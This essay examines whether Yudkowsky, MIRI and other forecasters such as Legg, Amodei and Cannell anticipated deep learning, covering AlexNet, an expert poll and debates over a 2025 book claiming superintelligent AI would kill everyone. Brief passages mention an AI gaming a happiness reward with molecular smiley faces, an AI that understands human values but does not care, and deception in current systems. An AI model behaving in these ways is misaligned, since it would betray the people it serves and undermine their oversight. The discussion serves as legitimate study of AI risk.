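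Also in 2008, he pointed out that a simple neural network can be mathematically identical to Naive Bayes, a standard method of classifying things by probability. Suppose a fruit is equally likely to be an apple or a lemon. It is round, which is three times as common among apples as among lemons, and red, which is twice as common. Naive Bayes treats the clues as independent and multiplies the ratios, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 6/7, that the fruit is an apple. A network unit can reach the same answer if its connection strengths are the logarithms of these ratios. It adds ln 3 and ln 2 to get ln 6, then applies an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns ln 6 into 6/7.

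Yudkowsky used the equivalence against people who were proud of not knowing how their networks worked. He argued that if such a program succeeded, it would have the structure of correct probabilistic reasoning, whether or not its designers had noticed. So he did not object in principle to a network giving the right answer. But the example involves a single unit and is not evidence that he expected very large networks to become generally intelligent.

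In a 2010 discussion, Yudkowsky could have said that the machine learning of the day could not lead to general AI, but he seems to have avoided saying so. He said instead that most projects advertised as general AI failed immediately. He attributed this to selection, because a sensible academic with a good partial solution would call it just "AI" to protect their reputation.

Other writing from those years is closer to the strong claim. One LessWrong reader who went through several of the posts concluded that Yudkowsky thought general AI could only come from something well understood. Yudkowsky had written enthusiastically about a robotics project that used neural networks, but its researchers were copying a biological mechanism they understood in detail. If this reading is right, he believed that neural networks could work but that networks nobody understood would not reach general intelligence.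 Because nobody fully understands the networks that deep learning produces, this belief would have ruled out, or nearly ruled out, the approach that later succeeded.

There is much better evidence that Yudkowsky did not expect deep learning to go so far so soon, because he has admitted it. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, he agreed that his intuition about neural networks had been wrong. LessWrong users disagree about how much he conceded. One took him to mean that he had thought neural networks would not work, while another, the independent writer Gwern Branwen, took him to mean only that he had doubted deep learning would progress from early successes such as AlphaGo to general AI.

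The narrower reading fits what Yudkowsky said in late 2021, when he and Ngo debated the significance of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. He called its abilities some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had worked on these models at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction" of them. But Yudkowsky still did not believe that developers could reach human-level performance by just scaling the same design up to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and training it on 10¹³ examples. Such a network would have about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which had 1.75 × 10¹¹.

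Richard Ngo also asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it became general. "Not especially that come to mind," Yudkowsky answered. He added that, given his view of the future, he would expect to know such things only in rare flashes of predictability.

Yudkowsky's answer was candid, and it would be unfair to treat it as a failed prediction. But it also means that he can claim little credit for foresight about the technology. By his own standard for judging forecasts, he earned no credit from GPT-3, while Amodei earned some.

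Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had specific ideas about how general AI might be built other than by adding more layers, but he would not describe them. He argued that publishing a true theory would do the world a disservice by helping people build the technology, and that a false one could not support a sound argument. Keeping the ideas secret may have been the responsible choice, but it means outsiders cannot check whether they were any good.

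Yudkowsky was more forthcoming about what he expected from 2021 onward. He thought it would be "quite weird" if AI systems that could converse like people and run their own companies remained poor at science for long. He also rated GPT-3 far below a person at the tenth percentile of human intelligence. Ngo proposed giving people an economics textbook for a month, then testing whether they could answer simple questions about inflation and prices better than GPT-3. He asked whether 0.5, 5 or 50 per cent of people would do better. Yudkowsky gave no figure, objecting that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He said a fairer test would have people read a thousand online arguments about inflation and then write their own.

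Later in their discussion, Yudkowsky said he thought many published scientific papers merely rearranged scientific-sounding sentences, so an AI that produced well-reviewed papers would not prove him wrong. Ngo found this reasonable but noted that it made it harder to find a test on which their predictions would differ.

In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky's "wild guess" was that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers", the network design behind the GPT models. Since the range starts at zero, he now allowed that existing methods might be enough. The dated record therefore shows a smaller change than the forum writer described. He had been sceptical of every existing approach, and came to think that deep learning might need at most two further ideas. She was right that a full public account of how his view changed is hard to find, but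 wrong to treat the change as a mistake he had never admitted. A passage she quoted in one of the same comments credits him with admitting it.

His view on safety has hardly changed. In the same talk, he described modern AI as "giant, inscrutable matrices" that developers adjust until they start working for reasons nobody can explain. But one critic on LessWrong argued that having thought other kinds of AI would be safer does little good "if no other paradigms ever had a chance".

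### Did the kind of AI matter to the argument?

The passage that credits Yudkowsky with admitting his mistake comes from Clara Collier's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the magazine *Asterisk*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Collier objected that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed", even though the systems Yudkowsky wrote about in 2008 were hand-coded and today's have a completely different architecture and training method. She argued that the story might have needed to change because the most capable AI systems learn from text written by people, which contains human values and ways of thinking.

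When the forum writer quoted the review during the fundraiser, Duncan Sabien of MIRI replied, stressing that he could not speak for Yudkowsky with authority. As he understood it, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build general AI, and his guesses about particular methods were tentative. Sabien said the central claim was that a system capable enough to end wars or defeat ageing would be extremely hard to make safe, however it was built. The choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was "never a crux", he said, though deep learning made things worse because its makers do not understand what they have made. He compared the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, where everyone knows who will win even though nobody can predict the middle of the game.

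Collier's complaint that Yudkowsky's conclusion never changed does not refute it by itself. Suppose that in 2008 someone put the risk of catastrophe at 90 per cent if general AI came from systems nobody understood, and at 60 per cent if it came from systems their makers understood. If they thought the two were equally likely, their overall estimate was 75 per cent. They should have become more worried when the poorly understood kind became more likely. Sabien describes Yudkowsky's reasoning in much the same way. That reasoning is sound only if the 90 per cent estimate still holds given what people have since learned about deep learning, so Collier's point about human text matters more than her complaint that the conclusion never changed.

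A much older dispute bears on this. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed rewarding an AI for human happiness, which it would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence might satisfy such a reward by producing tiny molecular smiley faces. He argued that people can see at once that these do not count as happiness because they draw on values that the training would not have captured. Collier's description of the older argument is incomplete, since Hibbard had proposed a system that learned from examples.

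Jacob Cannell, who in 2021 made the charge of a lost bet, argues that deep learning has weakened Yudkowsky's case. He says networks now learn complex concepts such as the human face with superhuman accuracy, so they might learn human values too. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people. In 2008 he allowed that the AI might make "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face" instead of a crude smiley. They say he worried that it would know what people value and not care.

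One LessWrong user finds the old posts more ambiguous than that. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky ridiculed the hope that a neural network could learn a difficult concept from examples, such as what makes a sequence of chess moves win. To the extent that his argument depended on machines failing to learn human concepts, the success of deep learning has weakened it, and he should have revised it. The argument about goals holds up better, because evidence that a network understands kindness is much weaker evidence that it will act kindly. Sabien also maintains that the book's online supplement responds at length to Collier's point about human text and answers it.

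Sabien's comparison with Stockfish illustrates what he believes without giving much reason to believe it. People know that Stockfish will win because it has played a great many games, and no comparable record exists for superintelligent AI. Another forum user objected that Sabien was defending the moderate claim that such AI would be hard to make safe, while the book makes the far more specific claim that it would kill everyone. This user argued that to support the book's claim, MIRI has to rule out outcomes such as an AI that strikes a deal with people or has no goals of its own, and that this requires details of how real systems work. Sabien saw no conflict between the two claims. He pointed to deception and other misbehaviour in current systems as things MIRI had predicted for years. But anyone who credits MIRI for those predictions should also give some weight to its wrong guesses about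 the technology.

Sabien is probably right that Yudkowsky's opinion of neural networks was secondary to the question of whether general AI would be dangerous, but it mattered far more to what MIRI worked on. Sabien acknowledged that the kind of AI matters if some kinds can be made reliably safe and others cannot. MIRI's search for approaches that would be easier to align depended on that possibility, and on one of those approaches reaching general AI before neural networks did. Its researchers had to estimate the chance of this in the 2010s, when the answer was much less clear than it is now.

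## 2012: the ImageNet result and what experts expected

In October 2012 a neural network won an image recognition contest by a margin that changed many specialists' minds about the method. The contest used pictures from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students had assembled with the help of paid online workers. Each year from 2010, teams trained programs on about 1.2 million of these pictures in 1,000 categories, then tested the programs on new ones. A program could give five labels for each picture and made an error only if none was correct.

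The winners of the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed features, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014). Programmers chose what to measure in a picture, such as the directions of the edges around a point, and a fairly simple statistical method then learned to sort pictures into categories using those measurements. The best error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011.

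### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a network now called AlexNet. As they explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), they gave it the raw colour values of the pixels and trained it to find useful features itself. In the first five of its eight layers, each unit took its input from only a small patch, and units in different places shared the same connection strengths. A detector for an edge or a blob of colour therefore worked anywhere in the picture, and the network had far fewer strengths to learn, though there were still 60 million.

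A network of that size can memorise its training pictures instead of learning what leopards have in common. To prevent this, the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. They also used a technique called dropout, switching off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step so that no unit could depend on particular others. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

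The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had been trained on the whole ImageNet collection. Some accounts give 16.4 per cent, which is the figure for the five networks trained only on the contest's own pictures. A single network reached 18.2 per cent, so averaging accounts for only a small part of the lead.

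Specialists were surprised partly because so few of them had been trying deep learning. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep learning model in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, the Toronto team recalled that most vision researchers thought a vision system needed careful design by people who understood the task. They also recalled that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of this type of network, because a neural network gave no insight into how to design such a system. The winners wrote this about four years after their victory and had reason to favour this account, but the list of entries supports it. Li's recollection supports it too, although she had not been on their side of the argument. In Understanding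 AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she recalls that she and most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

LeCun had described a network similar to AlexNet in 1998, with seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters, a thousandth of AlexNet's number. By 2012 researchers had far more labelled pictures and much faster chips. The Toronto team wrote in the original paper that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets". A reader in 2012 could therefore find the idea that scale alone would bring progress, though only in image recognition.

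The jump was large but not unheard of. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares it with earlier progress in the contest. The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, then by another 9.4 in 2012 if AlexNet's error rate is taken as 16.4 per cent. That is nearly four years' progress in one, so AlexNet arrived about three years early. On scales that give more credit for removing errors when few are left, it arrived four or six years early. All these estimates depend on a trend of only two years, and all fall short of the ten-year threshold AI Impacts uses to identify the most abrupt advances in technology.

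People who followed neural networks had seen evidence of progress before 2012. Hinton's group had obtained surprisingly good results in speech recognition in 2009. In a 2011 contest, a Swiss program correctly identified 99.46 per cent of German traffic signs, slightly more than the best of 32 human participants.

AlexNet left most of the question of general AI open. It classified photographs after training on more than a million that people had labelled. It did not plan, use language or pursue a goal, and nothing in the result showed that a larger version would. The Toronto team thought it had "many orders of magnitude to go" to match the part of the human visual system that recognises objects. Researchers who heard the result at a workshop in Florence disagreed about how general it was. Some doubted that other teams could reproduce it, or that the method would help to locate objects within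 a picture. Experiments took another year or two to settle both doubts in favour of neural networks.

### How people described it at the time

Andrej Karpathy, who did his PhD with Li, was pessimistic that same month. His blog post of 22 October 2012 was titled "The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away". *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) reproduces the photograph he used as an example, in which a man weighs himself in a locker room while President Obama, as a joke, presses a toe on the scale. To see why this is funny, a viewer has to know how scales work and realise that the man has not noticed the toe. AlexNet could only attempt to name the objects in the picture, which is far from that kind of understanding.

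A month later deep learning was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, reported "startling gains" in several fields but did not mention the ImageNet contest. He spent several paragraphs on a different competition, sponsored by the drug company Merck, that Hinton's students had won with no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets. He also described a lecture in China where Microsoft software transcribed the speaker's English and translated it aloud into Mandarin. The software got about one word in seven or eight wrong, compared with one in four or five for earlier systems. LeCun called such a jump in accuracy "very rare indeed", and Hinton said of the approach that "you just need to keep making it bigger and faster". Markoff noted that AI had a history of misplaced enthusiasm followed by collapse.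 The most ambitious prospects he mentioned were machines that could hold conversations, drive cars and work in factories.

The machine learning researcher John Langford had noticed four sessions on neural networks at a major conference in 2011 and thought the method might be making a comeback. In his blog post *Deep Learning 2012*, he called the year's results "a rare event in research: a significant capability breakout". He listed four signs of this, in order: a competition win, the spread of deep learning in speech recognition, support from industry and, last, gains in image recognition. He concluded that the method was now clearly worth investigating "for real applications with significant data".

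Google acted on the same judgement. Within months it paid $44 million for a company that Hinton and his two students had set up to sell, according to Understanding AI. That is about 25 times what MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together spent in 2014. The price is good evidence that well-informed people expected deep learning to be useful, but very little evidence about general AI, because better speech and image recognition could easily earn back the money.

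### The Müller and Bostrom poll

The best evidence of what experts thought about general AI comes from a poll that began a few weeks after the Florence workshop. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. Müller and Bostrom defined this as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table shows the median answers.

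| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

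The medians leave out people who answered "never". Only seven gave that answer for the 50 per cent date, but 28 did for the 90 per cent date. On average, respondents put the chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad at 31 per cent. The most cited authors put it at 21 per cent.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to such AI. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 47.9 per cent of respondents. Integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience tied at 42.0 per cent, followed by artificial neural networks at 39.6 per cent, faster hardware at 37.3 per cent and large datasets at 35.5 per cent.

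The 39.6 per cent is the share of respondents who ticked neural networks, not an estimate of the chance that neural networks would lead to general AI. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked, and a tick meant only that the approach might be among the main contributors. The percentages add up to about 474, so the average respondent ticked nearly five options, and neural networks received about one tick in twelve. The options also overlapped. Someone who expected brain-like networks to succeed might have ticked neuroscience, and cognitive science can inform almost any way of building AI. Deep learning as AlexNet used it combined three of the options (neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets), and the published totals do not show how many people chose all three.

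Selection probably affected the answers too. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The largest group had gone to Oxford to discuss general AI, and its median date for an even chance was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups' medians. People who thought the topic confused had a reason not to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused because he thought even formulating such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

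Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 28 people who had not replied to answer, and three did. The two from the most cited group expected general AI earlier than their colleagues, which is mildly reassuring but far too little evidence to settle the matter.

Among research approaches, the four groups differed significantly only on whole brain emulation, which 46 per cent of the general AI conference group ticked and none of the most cited authors did. Their views on neural networks might still have differed, because in a group of 29 people chance alone can move a share of 40 per cent by 18 points in either direction. The poll shows that neural networks were a respectable choice among several, but not their exact rank.

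### The other candidates

A safety researcher who took the poll seriously had good grounds for working on something else. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain finely enough to copy its wiring, then running the copy on a computer. It appealed to people worried about an AI's goals because a copied person would start out with human ones. Progress has been slow. Shakirov (2016) reports in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* that by 2015 researchers had mapped a block of brain cortex measuring 40 by 40 by 50 micrometres, which is 1/12,500 of a cubic millimetre. The European Union's Human Brain Project, whose founders had hoped to simulate a whole human brain, ran from 2013 to 2023 without doing so. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

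Cognitive architectures are programs that combine separate parts for functions such as memory, perception and planning, following a theory of how the mind is organised. Soar and ACT-R, both begun decades before 2012, are the best-known examples. Unlike neural networks, they offered an explicit account of how a system chooses what to do, and a safety researcher could inspect its goals and rules directly. Psychologists still use them to model human thinking, but none has come close to general AI. Part of the idea survives in many of today's AI agents, which surround a neural network with separate memory, tools and planning steps.

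Probabilistic programming was a younger method. The programmer describes how the data might have arisen, including whatever is uncertain, and the computer works backwards from the data to the likely causes. For instance, given a model of how people draw letters, it can infer the pen strokes behind a letter it has seen once. In 2015 such a program learned new handwritten characters from single examples about as well as people do, while neural networks at the time typically needed many. The approach appealed to people who wanted AI to be understandable. It is now a standard tool in statistics and the sciences, but it did not scale to general AI.

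The poll did not offer probabilistic programming as an option. The closest option, Bayesian nets (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another), came last with 2.6 per cent. That figure may be a misprint, because no whole number of people out of 170 gives that percentage.

### What a small field could have done

By the end of 2012, deep learning had produced a sudden success in vision and related successes in speech and drug discovery, and the leading researchers had publicly predicted that bigger networks would do better. But two earlier waves of enthusiasm for neural networks had ended in disappointment. Informed outsiders considered deep learning important for applications and mostly did not discuss whether it would lead to general AI. Shane Legg of DeepMind was one of the few exceptions.

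From this record, careful people could have defended a chance of about 5 to 30 per cent that deep learning would be the main route to general AI, with other ideas in a supporting role. This range is a judgement. Its lower end is a little below the one tick in twelve that neural networks received in the poll. Its upper end is below the 40 per cent of respondents who named them, because leading to general AI is a much stronger claim than contributing to it. The chance that deep learning would be enough without any new ideas was lower.

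Doing nothing is hard to defend anywhere in this range, because one person could have followed the field closely in a fraction of their working time by reading the main papers and going to a few conferences. *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), from IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, mentions a summer school on deep learning that LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng of Stanford organised in 2012. Someone watching from that year would have had new evidence every year. Shakirov gives the best ImageNet error as 11.2 per cent in 2013, 6.7 per cent in 2014 and 3.6 per cent in 2015, when the reported human figure was 5.1 per cent.

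In August 2013 MIRI published Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a study of how fast algorithms improve, with machine learning as one of the six areas. Grace found that improvements were mostly incremental and smooth over the years. According to AI Impacts' summary of the machine learning results, gains in accuracy had been shrinking steeply for decades, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. That was a fair reading of the long-run data, and it would not have led anyone to change plans quickly.

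Hiring one or two specialists would have taken 3 to 7 per cent of a field of thirty people. The Toronto team had released its code and used ordinary graphics cards, so equipment was not an obstacle. Recruitment would have been harder, because Google was bidding for the same people. The specialists could have done useful work, such as finding out what the networks had learned and how they failed. In December 2013 researchers from Google and several universities reported that they could make AlexNet mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Nobody could have counted on that discovery a year earlier, but it shows that the networks of the time could support research on reliability. They were much less suited to studying the safety field's central worry, because AlexNet had no goals that could go wrong.

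Whether the hire was worth it depends on which probability in the range one accepts. Suppose that other safety work kept its value whichever technology won, as MIRI intended for its own. At 30 per cent, a year of work on deep learning was the better choice only if it would be a little over three times as valuable as a year of that other work, should deep learning turn out to be the route. The first person in an empty area might well achieve that. At 5 per cent, it had to be 20 times as valuable, which is much harder to believe. At either figure, though, the specialist would also have given the field early warning, which helps everyone else decide when to move.

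Even at a probability of one in three, the same calculation does not justify redirecting most of the field. The thirtieth person to join would have added far less than the first, and there was not yet enough suitable work for thirty people. Redirecting the field after every such breakthrough would also have been a poor rule for other technologies. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, a public success at least as dramatic as AlexNet's, so a field following that rule would have moved to Watson first. IBM's attempts to turn Watson into a medical business later disappointed, and the company sold much of that business in 2022. Assigning one person to each breakthrough would have wasted only one post. A field of a few dozen people could have spared one, especially if it hired only after following the work closely for a year and confirming that the gains were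 continuing.

MIRI's reasons for working on something other than machine learning did not depend on believing that machine learning was weak. In October 2013 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, said in a conversation (transcript in MIRI 2014) that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought a safe system would need a very different design from the beginning. Yudkowsky, who spoke of a dangerous project "30 years from now", had little hope that anyone could make a powerful system safe later if it had not been designed for safety from the start. He was fairly relaxed about using a learned vision system as one part of a safe AI, but was not sure how much it would help.

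Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, disagreed with Yudkowsky. He thought that the more technical safety research was done, the later developers could add safety to a system's design. If he was right, it was worth starting safety work on neural networks early, whereas on Yudkowsky's view such work would have achieved little, however likely the networks were to succeed. One or two people who trained neural networks themselves could have begun to test which view was correct.

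## The few who expected neural networks to succeed

A few people expected neural networks, or something close to them, to lead to general AI, and some wrote this down years before it looked likely. Critics of the safety field can therefore argue that the outcome was foreseeable. This argument is better than one that cites today's AI, because it rests on documents from the time. But it works only if the forecasters had good reasons, and if other people could have told them apart from the many who were equally confident about something else.

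### Why somebody was bound to be right

Suppose 100 people are divided evenly among ten approaches to AI, and one approach wins. The ten who backed it will look prescient, even if nobody had any skill at forecasting. Later writers will interview those ten and quote their old essays, and hardly anyone will read the other 90.

Being right is still some evidence of skill. Suppose ten of the 100 have a real insight that gives them an even chance of picking the winner, while the other 90 are guessing and have one chance in ten. On average, five of the insightful people and nine of the guessers will be right. Someone who picked the winner therefore has a 36 per cent chance (5 in 14) of being insightful. That is well above the 10 per cent chance for someone chosen at random from the 100, but most of the people who picked the winner were still guessing.

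A second correct call raises the chance to 74 per cent and a third to 93 per cent, if the questions are unrelated. Someone who simply believes in neural networks will predict their success at vision, speech and Go for the same reason, so those three calls count for little more than one. False alarms have to count too. Reasons written down at the time also help, since a lucky guess seldom comes with the right explanation.

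### Shane Legg, 2009 to 2011

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has the best record of the people usually mentioned. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. He put 90 per cent of the probability between 2018 and 2036, and said he had been predicting 2025 for ten years. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, which leaves much more room for a late arrival.

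These dates were early even among enthusiasts. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises answers that experts on general AI gave in the same year. The median expert gave machines an even chance of passing a Turing test, which means being mistaken for a person in conversation, by 2040. A strong majority expected more from "integrative designs", which combine several methods, than from any narrow technical approach.

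Legg argued partly from computing power. The fastest supercomputers had been improving exponentially for decades, and he predicted that they would reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. The record in 2020 was 4.4 × 10¹⁷, and a machine passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, about two years later than he predicted. He also mentioned a paper in which graphics cards trained large deep belief networks, an early type of deep network, about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. Less than three years later, the Toronto team trained AlexNet on two such cards.

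Legg expected the algorithms to come from machine learning. He guessed that within ten years, deep belief networks and several related methods would produce models able to "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". He had in mind layered models that learn how data change over time and can generate similar data. GPT-2 loosely fit that description in 2019, although it was far from filling the role of a cortex and its design did not come from any of the methods he listed.

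Legg's remaining reason came from neuroscience. The brain appears to use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, and leading experts had told him they would understand this system within ten years. He told people who thought reinforcement learning irrelevant to general AI that the brain relies on it. Reinforcement learning did become important, first in game-playing programs and later in training language models. But engineers took it mostly from computer science, and the finer details of the brain that excited Legg contributed little.

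Legg did not rely on neural networks alone. According to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020s* (2009), an account of a talk he gave that year, he also presented a program based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to act well in any computable environment. The program could learn noughts and crosses and some simple prediction problems. Nobody has developed this approach into anything close to general AI.

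At the end of 2011 Legg added a prediction that was easier to check. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple problems it had not met before. By the end of 2019 separate systems had learned versions of each ability, but nobody had combined them all in one. The forecast was partly a plan for Legg's own company, DeepMind, which came close in 2022 with Gato, a network that captioned pictures, chatted, played video games and controlled a robot arm but did not process sound.

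Legg's main forecast is not yet settled. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives even odds that AI will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform by 2028, the same year he gave in 2011. Few forecasts from 2009 have needed so little revision. He made separate predictions about hardware, algorithms and capabilities, and his record seems to reflect more than luck, since most were right or a few years early.

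It is less clear whether anyone could have recognised it in 2009. In the comments under Legg's post, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how he could be 90 per cent confident when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Shulman gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT scientist with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who thought Legg's estimates were badly wrong. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right. He added that the few people he knew who followed the same fields had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

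Tenenbaum had a serious alternative, and later helped create the 2015 program that learned handwritten characters from single examples. An outsider reading the exchange could reasonably have given Legg's view some weight, but had no good way to know that Legg was the one to follow.

### Dario Amodei in 2013

Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford when he joined the October 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Steinhardt. According to Gwern Branwen's later summary, Amodei seemed to expect neural networks either to have no particular goals or to be easy to align and to confine to answering questions. He also seemed to think it would be easy to build networks that looked facts up in a database and reasoned about them in transparent logical steps. Gwern thinks these views have aged badly.

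The transcript MIRI published supports only part of this summary. Steinhardt, not Amodei, described the database system, as an example of something he believed Amodei found plausible, and Amodei did not object. Amodei himself supposed that Google might match the visual ability of the human cortex "maybe within 10 or 20 years". He acknowledged that nobody could understand exactly what such a system was doing internally, but doubted that an AI using such methods would necessarily be dangerous. According to the agreed summary (MIRI, 2014), he and Steinhardt also thought that it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI.

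That last opinion was wrong, or at least far too optimistic, because researchers still understand only part of what happens inside large networks. Amodei was more accurate about question-answering. Yudkowsky had said that an AI without goals might need 50 years more work than a safe AI with goals, yet the first widely used chatbots mostly answered questions. When another LessWrong user raised this with Gwern, he replied that language models imitate people and are nothing like a transparent database. Developers have also since turned many of these models into agents that pursue tasks.

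Amodei also suggested that an AI could explain its proposed steps and learn from people's feedback on them, and developers later used a version of this idea to train chatbots. But he did not predict in the conversation that neural networks would lead to general AI. He assumed they would handle perception, and he disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger. His reputation for foresight comes from his later views on scaling, for which Yudkowsky gave him some credit. The 2013 transcript therefore does not support critics who say the outcome was visible then.

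Another exchange in the transcript helps them more. Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky had heard of deep belief networks, but he thought they were a different kind of method, better justified than the networks whose makers had been proud of not understanding them. Steinhardt told him they were the same thing under a new name. This was a year after the ImageNet result, and a doctoral student could correct him in one sentence, so keeping up with the field did not require foresight.

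### Jacob Cannell's essay of 2015

In June 2015, Jacob Cannell, who later accused MIRI of losing a bet against deep learning, published *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which contrasted two theories of the brain. In one, evolution built many specialised circuits for jobs such as recognising faces. In the other, which Cannell defended, evolution supplied a general learning procedure, a system of rewards and a rough layout, and people learn nearly everything else. If he was right, engineers would not have to design each mental ability separately.

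Cannell's best evidence was a study published in 2000, in which scientists rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That area developed features typical of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Cannell also cited blind people who find their way by echoes and process them largely in "visual" parts of the brain. Deep learning added indirect support, because similar methods were by then succeeding at vision, speech and Atari games.

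From this he concluded that general AI could arrive around the time people could train networks about as powerful as a brain, measured roughly by numbers of neurons and connections. At the time, a single graphics card could run about 10 million artificial neurons with 10 billion connections. He put the brain at about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, 10,000 times as many of each. A large organisation could afford 10,000 cards, so he thought general AI might be "surprisingly close", though he gave no date.

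Cannell's broad claims have held up well. Fairly simple learning methods became far more capable with larger networks and more data, and he was right to stress that what a system learns depends mainly on what it is trained on. His rule about timing is harder to assess. GPT-3 wrote fluent prose with 175 billion parameters, less than a five-hundredth of his figure for the brain's connections, so by that measure language arrived much earlier than his rule predicted. When Cannell later claimed that the essay had been proved right, he compared the total computation used in training instead of the number of connections.

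Cannell was mostly wrong about how AI would be designed. He expected general AI to resemble the brain closely, and described at length how a region called the basal ganglia might direct the rest. The transformer draws very little on neuroscience. He also hoped to test AI in simulated worlds that contained no computers, so that it would not know it was in a simulation. Developers instead trained their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, much of it about computers and AI.

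One reader objected that brain regions have much the same specialities in everyone, and that networks needed far more examples than people do. The reader added that whenever a technique becomes fashionable in AI, someone announces that this is how the brain works, until the fashion passes. Cannell replied that the ferret and echo studies decisively refuted innate specialisation in the cortex. His answer on the biology was reasonable, but the warning about fashion was also sound, and nobody could have known in 2015 that this fashion would last. Another critic wrote that nobody thought larger networks alone would solve the remaining problems, which would need new designs with more knowledge built in. The transformer was a new design, but it had less knowledge about its task built in than the vision networks of 2012.

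Cannell therefore passes the test of having given his reasons at the time, and the most important of them were right. However, nearly all his correct predictions follow from one theory, so they are weaker evidence of good general judgement than the same number of independent predictions would be. His essay also appeared almost three years after the ImageNet result, so it shows what a well-read outsider could argue shortly before 2016, but not what one could have argued in 2012.

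### Wrong, or just unlucky?

Gwern thinks that he and everyone else except Legg misjudged the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg was half wrong about why it would succeed. In 2008, Gwern thought it was obvious that some neural network could reach general intelligence, since brains do, but the networks of the day were so unimpressive that success seemed very far off. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of their keenest promoters, could point to little more than a victory in a contest to read handwritten digits.

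Another LessWrong user remembered the period differently and pointed to Geoffrey Hinton's 2007 lecture at Google. Hinton had trained a network to compress images of handwriting into a few dozen units and then reconstruct them. It could learn to do this from unlabelled data, which is far easier to collect, and then needed only a little labelled data to recognise the characters. The user considered this the first real leap in decades. The result was promising, though limited to handwriting.

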